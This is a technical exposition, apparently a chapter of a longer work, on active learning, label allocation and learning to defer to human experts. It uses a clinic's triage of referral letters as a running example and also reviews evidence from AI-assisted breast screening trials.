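Better guesses about the variances are sometimes available. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small language model's uncertainty to guess where a larger model's accuracy would vary most. On a standard set of exam questions, the estimate's squared error was on average about 16% lower than with uniform random sampling, and close to the error with known variances. Part of that gain probably comes from grouping the questions, not from allocating labels unevenly across the groups.

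### Buying judgements about actions nobody took

The clinic can also pay for judgements about actions that nobody took. If it uses them only in the reward model of a doubly robust estimate, as *CANDOR* suggests, their bias adds variance instead of biasing the result. Xiang and colleagues worked out when a first judgement is worth having. Consider one action in one kind of case, with $n$ real outcomes on record, and let $\mu$ be the chance that the old procedure took that action. Real outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, and judgements have a bias of $\varepsilon$ and a variance of $\sigma^2+\Delta$. Looking at this action alone, the first judgement does not increase the error if

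$$\varepsilon^2\le(1-\mu)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\sigma^2-\Delta\right).$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\Delta=0.1$. If the clinic has 4 outcomes and the old procedure took the action 20% of the time, the clinic can tolerate a bias of up to about 0.41 in the judgement. A bias that large shifts the new average by only about 0.08, because the judgement makes up a fifth of it. By comparison, the average of the four real outcomes has a standard error of 0.25. If the clinic has 100 outcomes and the old procedure took the action 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.12.

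The second limit may be too strict because the condition ignores the other actions. Xiang and colleagues show that the factor $1-\mu$ disappears from the full calculation if the reward model has no overall bias for that kind of case. The limits are then about 0.46 and 0.39.

Whether to collect more judgements depends on both their bias and their noise. The table shows the four possible patterns for the example with 4 outcomes and a 20% chance of the action.

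| Excess variance $\Delta$ | Bias $\varepsilon$ | Error as the clinic buys more judgements | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Falls | As many as possible |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Falls, then rises | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Rises, then falls | At least 6, or none |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Rises | None |

In the third row, a program that considered one judgement at a time would never buy any, although a large batch would help. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm therefore plans the purchases together. In a simulated clinic with four artificial sources of judgements, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with buying nothing. In a second test, based on records from an online tutoring system, three language models supplied the judgements and the algorithm reduced the error by 10.77%. A simple rule that kept buying the judgement with the largest improvement per unit of cost achieved a 10.6% reduction,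 so joint planning added little in this test.

These figures apply only if the clinic already knows how biased and noisy each source is. When bias and noise were estimated from pilot data, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. The pilots collected 20 judgements from every source for every combination of case and action. In the simulated clinic, that meant 40,000 pilot judgements to plan how to collect at most 1,000 more. Language models can supply that many, but a specialist can't. Neither test used human experts.

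### Precise estimates and better decisions

Neyman's rule assigns more labels where the answers vary more, whether or not those labels could change a decision. If the clinic considered the rates of urgency for dizziness (50%) and back pain (9%) equally important, the rule would assign 64 of 100 labels to dizziness, although only the back-pain rate is close to the threshold for marking a letter urgent.

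The clinic could give back pain more weight, but no fixed weight fully solves the problem. Ye and colleagues justify minimising weighted squared error by assuming that the loss from a decision changes smoothly with the estimate. But the clinic's decision switches abruptly at the threshold, so an error in the estimated rate affects the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side.

Liu and colleagues found that an allocation can improve most estimates and still make it harder to identify the best system. The uneven allocation lowered the error for 13 of 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.21% of trials, compared with 99.07% for proportional sampling. Identifying the best system depends mostly on the few systems near the top. The uneven allocation made comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals less reliable, mainly because it made the individual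 estimates less precise.

Good decisions can also require much less precision than good estimates. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) studies how to choose which of $M$ groups should receive a scarce treatment. Estimating every group's benefit to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $M/\varepsilon^2$. The paper shows that, for natural distributions of benefits, about $M/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to achieve the same total benefit. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a tenth as many, ignoring constant factors. Rough estimates are enough to identify the groups that benefit a lot or hardly at all, and confusing two groups with nearly equal benefits barely reduces the total.

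## When does choosing queries carefully fail to beat random choice?

Random choice often does nearly as well as a strategy for choosing queries carefully, or better. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested three strategies on four text-classification datasets, using three kinds of model, running each experiment ten times and labelling up to 20% of the documents. A strategy beat random choice in only 60.9% of the comparisons. On a different task, picking out names in text, the strategies consistently beat random choice.

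Later comparisons have also found small gains from active selection. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) used three image datasets, budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 labels and 20 repeats. Active selection improved average accuracy over the whole run by 1% to 4% relative to random choice. Starting from a pretrained model and training on altered copies of the labelled images improved it by up to 60%, with the labels still chosen at random. Combining these methods with some active selection strategies improved it slightly more.

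Compared with random choice, a bad strategy can lose much more accuracy than a good one gains. Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, ran each test on five data splits with ten seeds per split. On a standard set of small photographs, random choice reached 69.4% accuracy, the best single strategy 71.2%, and the worst, CoreSet, 58.7%. CoreSet spreads the labels as widely as possible over the data. It was the best strategy, however, for predicting the effects of altering genes in two types of immune cell. All these experiments used stored labels instead of asking live experts.

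Published rankings of strategies disagree widely, and small experiments may be one reason. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, strategy, model, batch size and starting labels. Rankings from random samples of fewer than 2,000 combinations could differ greatly from the full ranking, and five of the 17 earlier studies it lists were smaller than that. The software also affected the results, which had a correlation of only 44.5% between two implementations of one strategy.

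### Too few labels to judge uncertainty

A program's uncertainty scores come from a model fitted to the labels it already has, so the first scores, which are based on few labels, can be nearly useless. If 10% of the clinic's letters are urgent, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of including no urgent ones. A program trained on such a sample has no evidence of what an urgent letter looks like. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

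One remedy is to choose the first batch without using the model. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, compared ways to do this on ten text datasets, using seven language models to represent the texts and five random seeds. A method that groups similar texts and labels typical members of each group won most often for first batches of up to about 300 labels. For larger batches, random choice was competitive. The benefit was large for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and marginal for a task with two categories. CoreSet did worse than a random first batch.

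The cold start can also be short. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random choice over 100 seeds, using a simple model that started with 20 correct labels, at least three from each class. On breast cancer data, uncertainty sampling was ahead on average after five more labels. Its lead peaked at 2.5 percentage points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 points with 400.

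### A model that cannot fit the truth

Suppose the clinic's program scores each letter from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly over the range. The program can only choose a cut-off and mark every letter above it urgent. The letters that are actually urgent score between 10 and 50 or above 80. If all mistakes count equally, the best cut-off is 10, which misclassifies the 30% of letters between 50 and 80. A cut-off of 80 misclassifies the 40% between 10 and 50.

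If the first few labels happen to suggest a cut-off of 80, uncertainty sampling will keep selecting letters just above and below 80. Their labels will all fit that cut-off, so the program will settle on the worse rule, which will look almost perfect on the labels collected. Labels for randomly chosen letters would eventually reveal the mistake.

Theorists long doubted that active learning could help much in such cases. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) recounts earlier results that, without assumptions about the labels, it cannot in general do much better than random choice. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that the best possible method nevertheless has an advantage for every class of models. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of the best model in the class, and suppose the program should come within $\varepsilon$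 of it. Leaving out the complexity of the class and constant factors, the main terms in the number of labels are

$$\text{random: } \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{active: } \frac{\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The possible saving is therefore large when the best model is nearly perfect and modest when it is often wrong. The guarantee applies to an algorithm Hanneke designed for the purpose, but uncertainty sampling can still get stuck at 80.

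### Near-duplicates in a batch

Specialists usually label letters in batches, and a program that scores each letter separately can fill a batch with near-copies. If one back-pain letter has the highest score, 19 similar letters may come next. The first few labels might have been enough, but the program refits the model only after all 20. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) found that smaller batches can improve active learning on medical scans but require more rounds of training.

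Choosing varied cases avoids labeling duplicates, but choosing for variety alone can waste labels on unusual cases. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), a strategy that considered only variety performed consistently poorly in some of the image tests, while strategies that also used the model's predictions had modest early leads over random choice.

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, combined uncertainty with variety in a method for 3D medical scans. The method fills 66% of each batch with equal numbers of image patches for each predicted structure, such as a kidney or tumour, and the rest with the most uncertain patches of any kind. It also adds a lot of random noise to the scores in the first rounds and less later. Across 24 settings with four seeds each, it was the only method that generally beat an improved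 form of random choice. It also did well on four further datasets without tuning.

### Hard cases get bad labels

Letters that are hard for the program to classify may also be hard for the specialist. Suppose the program gives a letter a 50% chance of being urgent. A specialist who is right 95% of the time on such letters supplies 0.71 bits of information, while one who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03. A strategy that treats every answer as correct would give both queries the same priority.

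Uy tested how much this matters by simulating an expert who erred most often near the boundary between the two classes. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 points on all three datasets, averaged over budgets of 20 to 120 labels. On the breast cancer data, concentrating errors on hard cases reduced this lead by about a point more than spreading errors evenly at the same overall rate. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Even when an average of 30% of labels were wrong, uncertainty sampling did no worse than random choice averaged over these budgets, so noisy labels seem more likely to shrink its advantage than to reverse it.

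*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes sending uncertain cases to the more reliable labellers and limiting the expected share of errors in each batch. The error rates in its tests were based on real crowd workers, but a model generated most of the labels. The method also requires a choice of labellers, which a clinic with one specialist does not have.

### Labels chosen for another model

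Labels often stay in use after the model they were chosen for is replaced. If the clinic replaces its program in two years, it will train the new one on 100 letters chosen because the old one was uncertain about them. Lowell and colleagues trained one kind of text classifier on examples chosen for another, and it beat a classifier trained on randomly chosen examples in only 37.5% of cases. When the task was finding names in text, the chosen examples still helped the second model. But *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that even on this kind of task, examples chosen for one language model were less useful for another of similar size. Choosing letters at random is safer if the clinic expects to change models.

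### Better predictions, same decisions

A strategy can also improve predictions without improving decisions. This happens with the chest-pain letters described earlier, because the program would mark them urgent under either plausible rate.

Uy's telescope data show a more harmful version. The task was to separate gamma rays from background events, where accepting a background event is worse than missing a gamma ray. After 120 correct labels, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 1.1 points higher with uncertainty sampling than with random choice. But when false alarms were limited to 5% of background events, uncertainty sampling's detection rate for gamma rays was 8.3 points lower. This is probably because it chose cases with predictions near 50%, while a strict limit on false alarms moves the decision threshold away from 50%. The clinic's threshold of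 9% is also far from 50%.

The measure of error also matters for numerical predictions. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) tested active selection on the design of a car part. Active selection reduced large errors, but its average absolute error was 0.063 with about 76,000 labels, compared with 0.050 for random choice with 60,000. Random choice was better if the harm from an error is proportional to its size.

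Strategies that score one case at a time can also neglect common cases that would take few queries to get right. Suppose 40% of the clinic's letters are about earache, and the program assigns equal probability to 0% and 18% of these being urgent. The other letters cover 60 rare symptoms, each in 1% of letters and each equally likely to be always urgent or never urgent. A label on a rare symptom gives 1 bit of information, while the first label on earache gives 0.1 bits.

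| How the clinic spends 20 labels | Expected saving per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|
| Highest information gain (20 rare symptoms) | 100 |
| Random letters | about 207 |
| Earache only | about 192 |

Random choice does twice as well as information gain here because it automatically takes more labels from the common group. Weighting each information gain score by the number of later letters the label affects would correct much of this gap.

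### Mixing and switching strategies

Since nobody knows in advance which strategy will work, the clinic could divide its budget among several, including random choice. A random share guards against blind spots and allows unbiased evaluation. In Gupta and Lopez's tests, an equal split beat purely random choice in five of seven setups but lost in the two photograph setups, where it kept using part of the budget on CoreSet.

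A program can instead learn which strategy to use. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, treat this as a contextual bandit in which each action is a strategy:

1. Set aside a small random control group of labelled cases.
2. For each strategy, predict from the number of labels so far how much its next batch would improve the model. Add a bonus if the prediction is uncertain.
3. Let the strategy with the highest total choose the whole batch.
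4. Retrain the model, measure the improvement on the control group, and update the predictions using recent rounds.

The switching method was tested on four tabular datasets, with two strategies to switch between. With batches of 10 to 25 queries, it beat an older switching method on every dataset, usually by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. With batches of 5, the results were mixed. On two of the four datasets, it never matched the better of its two strategies used alone. The main comparison did not include random choice.

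Learning from a control group is difficult when the group is small. With 50 control letters, measured accuracy moves in steps of 2 points, so the program may not detect that a batch improved the model by half a point. Switching between strategies also uses up rounds on poor ones, and a clinic may have only a few rounds.

Gupta and Lopez's method, FractAL, lets every strategy choose part of each batch. After retraining, it estimates how the loss on a separate validation set would change if each strategy's cases counted slightly more. It then multiplies the helpful strategies' shares of the batch by up to about 20 and rescales all the shares, leaving each strategy at least about one case per batch.

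| Task and measure | Random | Equal split | FractAL | Best single strategy, known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 3 strategies (accuracy) | 69.4% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Photographs, 8 strategies (accuracy) | 69.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Metabolic network (squared error) | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| T-cell genes (precision–recall score) | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.364 | 0.370 |

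FractAL beat random choice in all seven setups, while each of the five other switching methods lost to random choice in at least one. But the validation set for photographs contained 1,024 labels, about as many as two batches. Random choice doesn't need those labels to pick cases, so they could have been used for training instead. A clinic with 100 queries could not label a validation set that large.

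### How experiments flatter active selection

Most experiments use the dataset's labels as the expert's answers, so the simulated expert never tires or makes a mistake. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) criticises this practice and notes that people make labelling errors even on simple perceptual tasks.

Researchers can also choose the best strategy after seeing the results. In Lowell and colleagues' text tests, at least one strategy beat random choice in 75% of combinations, compared with 60.9% for a strategy picked in advance. A clinic that wanted to compare strategies first would have to pay for several sets of labels, when its aim was to pay for fewer. Lüth and colleagues (2025) call this the validation paradox. Tuning a model's settings on a large labelled set causes the same problem. Werner and colleagues used default settings for this reason, and argue that tuning gives uncertainty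 sampling an unfair advantage.

Comparisons with random choice can mislead when the random baseline is weak or run only once. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that results for random choice differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so a single random run is weak evidence. In *nnActive*, which involved more than 7,500 training runs, all the active methods beat ordinary random choice, which mostly picked empty background from the scans. None reliably beat a random method that made sure to include the organs and tumours.

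Finally, most studies count queries, although it is experts' time that costs money. Outlining a tumour takes much longer than confirming that a patch is empty, and *nnActive*'s best active method probably required the most work from annotators. Computation can also cause delays. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI judges compared pairs of language-model answers. Actively selecting the pairs made each training cycle take about 20 times as long but didn't consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model.

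Suppose a typical letter takes the clinic's specialist 2 minutes and a hard one takes 6. If 100 hard letters train the program as well as 200 random ones, active selection halves the number of queries but increases the specialist's time from 6 hours 40 minutes to 10 hours.

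## Which cases should go to an expert when only some can?

When the program is making live decisions, the clinic should send the specialist the letters where the specialist would improve most on the program's decision. These may not be the letters the program is least sure about, because the specialist may find those hard too. We assume for now that the clinic knows, or has estimated from past cases, how well the program and the specialist do on each kind of letter.

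### Ranking cases by gain

The gain from handing over a letter $x$ is the program's expected penalty minus the specialist's:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{program}}\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{specialist}}\mid x].$$

If the specialist can take 100 letters, the clinic should send the 100 with the largest gains, leaving out any with a negative gain. If it sent a letter with a gain of 0.1 and kept one with a gain of 0.8, swapping them would raise the total gain by 0.7 without adding to the specialist's workload. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved the same result for a cap on the share of cases. Under the best rule, the expert gets every case with a gain above a threshold, set at the lowest value that respects the cap without falling below 0.

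In this example the specialist is weak on dizziness, and equally accurate on urgent and routine patients with the same symptom.

| Letters about | Number | Chance of urgency | Program's expected penalty | Specialist's accuracy | Specialist's expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 60 | 50% | 0.50 | 80% | 1.10 | −0.60 |
| Chest pain | 80 | 60% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
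| Back pain | 60 | 9% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Anything else | 800 | 2% | 0.20 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Ranking by gain sends the specialist all 60 back-pain letters and 40 from the last group, which lowers the week's expected penalty from 276 to about 220. If the clinic instead sent the letters with chances closest to 50%, the specialist would get all the dizziness letters and 40 about chest pain, and the penalty would rise to about 309. The program marks every dizziness letter urgent, so it misses no urgent patients in that group, while the specialist misses one in five. Ranking by the program's expected penalty alone would lower the penalty to about 251, achieving less than half the possible saving.

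When several specialists take turns, the clinic should average the penalties for their errors, rather than average their answers. Suppose a patient can safely wait four weeks, and half the specialists would answer two weeks and the other half six. The average answer is right, but whichever specialist gets the letter will be off by two weeks.

### Learning to defer

A clinic rarely knows these penalties, so the program has to learn from past cases when to hand over a decision. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this problem learning to defer. The program learns a model that makes decisions and a referral rule $s(x)$, which is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

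$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-s(x))\,\ell(\text{model's decision},y)+s(x)\,\ell(\text{expert's decision},y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the right answer. The training data must therefore include both the right answers and the expert's decisions.

An older approach, rejection learning, applies the same fixed penalty to every referral instead of using the expert's actual loss. Madras and colleagues showed that this amounts to assuming the expert's expected loss is the same on every case. Under that assumption, it is enough to refer cases where the model's own expected loss exceeds a threshold. In their example of why the expert's loss matters, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still make the decision if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

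Researchers tested learning to defer on court records, using it to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. A second model simulated the human expert. It had an extra fact about each defendant, but the researchers reversed 30% of its answers for younger people, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. Learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every referral rate, because it sent the simulated human more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combination also beat both the model and the simulated human alone.

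The system's loss is hard to minimise directly, because small changes to the referral rule can abruptly change who decides a case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the problem into ordinary classification by adding "defer" as an extra label. The program assigns a probability to each label, including "defer", and picks the highest. If the expert's answer was $m$, the loss on a training case is

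$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term favours the right label, and the second favours deferral on cases the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best rule when all mistakes count equally. That rule defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a letter has a 70% chance of being urgent and the specialist is right on 80% of such letters. The ideal outputs for "urgent", "routine" and "defer" are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their sum of 1.8, which gives 39%, 17% and 44%. The specialist gets the letter because "defer" has the highest output.

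A more general version of the loss can account for the clinic's mistakes not being equally serious. It weights each option by the highest possible penalty for that patient minus the option's own penalty. For an urgent patient whom the specialist would classify correctly, "urgent" and "defer" both get a weight of 10 and "routine" gets 0. For a routine patient whom the specialist would classify correctly, "routine" and "defer" both get a weight of 1.

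### Training the model and the referral rule together

A simpler method trains the model on its own, trains a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compares the two. This can work well if the first model is flexible enough to fit all the cases. A less flexible model may be less accurate on the cases it will decide because it is also trained to fit cases the expert will take.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a model that can only draw a straight line between the classes. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and a straight line would separate the classes well in the smaller group. A model trained on everyone is likely to draw a line that fits neither group well. If the model and the referral rule are trained together, the expert can take the larger group and the model can fit its line to the smaller one.

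Okati and colleagues measured the effect on 72 artificial data points. The curve they used was too simple to fit all the points, and their simulated experts were more accurate on some points than others.

| How the model learned | Referral rule in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| On all cases | None | 0.0053 |
| On all cases | The best one for this model | 0.0020 |
| Together with a referral rule | The best one for this model | 0.0009 |
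| Together with a referral rule | The one for the other model | 0.0031 |

Their algorithm finds the cases on which the model does worst relative to the expert, up to the cap, and refits the model on the rest. It repeats these steps several times. A new case has no known answer to compare with, so the algorithm also trains a separate model to predict which cases to send to the expert.

They then tested the algorithm on tweets that might contain hate speech and on images of galaxies. To simulate an expert's answer, they drew one of the labels that several people had given each item, and they treated the most common label as the truth. On each dataset, the algorithm's lowest error across all the caps they tried was lower than that of any of four alternatives, including one based on confidence. It reached that error when people could take up to 80% of the tweets or 60% of the images, far more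 than the clinic's 10%.

Training the two together is risky because the model does badly on cases it never learned to decide, as the last row of the table shows. If the clinic's specialist were ill for a week, the program would have to sort those letters itself. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against joint training for this reason. Separate training is probably the safer choice for a clinic with a flexible model and an unpredictable staff rota.

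### Asking for information instead of a decision

In the clinic example, handing over a dizziness letter raises the expected penalty by 0.60. If the program instead asked for the specialist's opinion and made the decision itself, it would mark the letter urgent whatever the specialist answered, as with the 50% letter earlier, so the query would not change the expected penalty. For the other letters in the table, the program would follow the specialist's answer, so asking and handing over would have the same result.

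Asking can do better than handing over if the expert supplies more than a decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* trains a standard model $f(x)$ and an enriched model $g(x,h)$, which also receives the expert's input $h$. If the system may ask about a share $\beta$ of cases, the best rule is to ask when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(x,h),y)\mid x]>\tau_\beta.$$

The threshold $\tau_\beta$ is the $(1-\beta)$ quantile of this difference over all cases, or 0 if the quantile is negative. With a 10% budget, the system asks about the 10% of cases where the expert's input should reduce the loss most. Deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's decision.

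In one test, the system had to tell from a chest X-ray whether the patient was healthy. At least three physicians had checked each of the roughly 4,400 X-rays for four conditions, and their answers were used to simulate an expert. When the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, asking was no more accurate than deferral. When the enriched model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral.

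That improvement came when the system asked about 90% of the X-rays. The system beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it asked about at least 95%. The richer input also combined the opinions of several physicians, so it would require several queries per X-ray. The test therefore gives little reason to expect the same benefit from one specialist who can answer questions about a tenth of the cases.

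The training method also affected accuracy at low budgets. One version trained the enriched model first and then relied on it too heavily, so the standard model was undertrained. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per query during training raised this version's accuracy by about 16% when the system could query an expert on only a tenth of the X-rays.

### Several experts with different skills and workloads

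*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research on deferral considers one model and one human. A clinic with several specialists must also choose who gets each letter. If the specialists charge fees but have unlimited time, the clinic can pick the option with the lowest expected loss plus fee, which is how Montreuil and colleagues define the cost of a decision. It would then choose a junior specialist with an expected loss of 0.3 and a fee of 0.1 (0.4 in total) over a senior one with an expected loss of 0.1 and a fee of 0.5 (0.6 in total).

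Workload limits make the choice harder because the best person for one letter may be more useful on another. In this example, each specialist has time for one more letter.

| | Gain from the senior specialist | Gain from the junior specialist |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Second letter | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The senior specialist is the better choice for both letters. If the clinic assigns the first letter to the senior specialist and the second to the junior one, the total gain is 0.9, compared with 1.3 for the opposite assignment.

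The general problem is to choose all the assignments at once. Let $g_{ij}$ be the gain from giving letter $i$ to specialist $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the clinic makes that assignment and 0 otherwise. If specialist $j$ can take $H_j$ letters, the clinic solves

$$\max_A\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}A_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_jA_{ij}\le1,\quad\sum_iA_{ij}\le H_j.$$

Alves and colleagues use standard optimisation software to solve a similar problem for each batch of cases. Only this step uses the workload limits, so the clinic can change them every day without retraining anything. A fixed penalty for consulting each expert is less suitable because it does not change when an expert has a day off.

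The program also needs information about each expert's strengths. Many methods learn these from training data in which every expert has judged every case, but few organisations have such data. Alves and colleagues instead train one model of the whole team on records with a single expert decision per case. The expert's identity is one of the inputs, so the model can learn what the experts have in common as well as how they differ.

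The method was tested on artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts who each had about 2,900 past decisions. The analysts and an automatic classifier had to share the suspicious applications roughly equally, so the test was more about who should decide each case than about how many cases people should see.

One scenario set the cost of missing a fraud at 1 and the cost of rejecting an honest customer at 0.057. The average cost per 100 cases was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. A competing method that modelled each analyst separately and assigned cases one at a time cost 3.63. Across six scenarios, the new method's costs were 6% to 15% below the competing method's, but in one of them it was not reliably better than random assignment. When false alarms had the lowest cost, the program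 could not predict which decisions the analysts were likely to get right.

If cases are assigned by skill and the best analyst gets the hardest ones, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may underrate the analyst. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining. Skill can also change during the day, so *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert's accuracy as depending on how many cases the expert has already handled.

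### Learning the experts' strengths with fewer queries

If the clinic doesn't have a record of past decisions, it has to ask experts for new ones. Having ten specialists each judge 10,000 old letters would take 100,000 queries. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by asking at most one expert about each training case. The right answers are already known, so each query only reveals whether that expert would have been right.

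Their method adapts importance-weighted active learning, described earlier, to the choice of experts. It starts with a large set of possible routing rules, each of which scores every expert for every case. For each training case, the program then takes the following steps:

1. Keep the routing rules whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest.
2. Pick one of the $n$ experts at random, with equal chances.
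3. Find how much the remaining rules disagree about this expert $k$ on this case $x$, and use that as the probability of asking:
$$p_k(x)=\max_{r,r'}\big[\ell(r,x,k)-\ell(r',x,k)\big].$$
4. If the expert answers, give the answer a weight of $n/p_k(x)$ and refit the routing rule.

Here $\ell(r,x,k)$ is the loss, scaled between 0 and 1, that rule $r$ incurs on the case if expert $k$ is right. The loss is small when the rule gives expert $k$ a high score. The weight corrects for both random choices.

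For $T$ training cases, the main terms in the bound on the expected number of queries are

$$\mathcal{E}^*T+n\sqrt T,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the set of rules. $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the loss of the best routing rule in the set. In the *realisable case*, this loss is 0 and only the second term remains, so four times as many training cases would only double the bound. A sharper analysis reduces the growth in this case from $\sqrt T$ to a power of $\log T$. Asking every expert about every case takes $nT$ queries. The bound assumes that at least one expert is right on each case, and if even the best rule makes many mistakes, the number of queries can still grow in proportion to $T$.

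DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets with simulated experts. Each expert was always right about one class and guessed at random on the others. The final accuracy was about the same as when every expert was asked about every case. The method used 35% to 40% as many queries on datasets with two classes, and less than 30% as many on datasets with more.

Much of this saving comes from asking no more than one expert per case. With two experts, that limit alone halves the number of queries, so a figure of 35% to 40% means that the program still consulted an expert on 70% to 80% of cases. With 26 experts, the limit alone would cut queries to under 4%. The experiments did not include a program that always asks one random expert, so they do not show how much the varying probabilities add.

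### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best field evidence on rationing experts' time. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists are in short supply and interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. AI could help by choosing which mammograms need a second reader.

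The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, unlike the 900 letters that the clinic's specialist never sees. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, or 44% fewer with AI. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the rate of false positives was almost the same.

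Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. A stricter test is the number of *interval cancers*, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The decrease could easily be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

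Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found in the next round anyway, or never have caused symptoms. The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can use far fewer readings without missing more cancers. It cannot show how much of the extra detection came from choosing the right mammograms for a second reading, because the highlighted areas may also have helped the radiologists.

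Results from other countries are similar. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while the reading workload fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither was a randomised trial, so differences between the groups of women or their radiologists may explain part of the improvement.

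## How can a system learn when to ask while it is already deciding?

The clinic can send the specialist the letters with the largest gains only if it knows those gains. A new clinic has no record of how often its program is right about each symptom, so it has to find out while patients are waiting. Each query to the specialist then both decides the patient's case and shows whether the program would have got it right.

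### How a lucky start can end the learning

Suppose every mistake costs the same amount and a review by the specialist costs a fifth of that. The program should then decide a letter itself only if it is right more than 80% of the time on letters of that kind. On one kind, it is right only 60% of the time. The specialist reviews the first three letters of that kind, and from then on the program compares its average score on them with 80%.

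The program has a 21.6% chance ($0.6^3$) of being right on all three. Its average is then 100%, so it decides every later letter of this kind itself, and under selective feedback the average never changes. The expected loss is 0.4 per letter instead of 0.2, which is equivalent to 100 extra mistakes over 500 letters.

A later run of luck can have the same effect. If the program is right on two of the first three letters, it keeps asking, but three more correct answers would raise its average to 83% and end the reviews. Such cases bring the total chance of getting stuck to about 34%. By contrast, a program that underestimates its accuracy corrects the error, because it keeps sending letters to the specialist and getting results.

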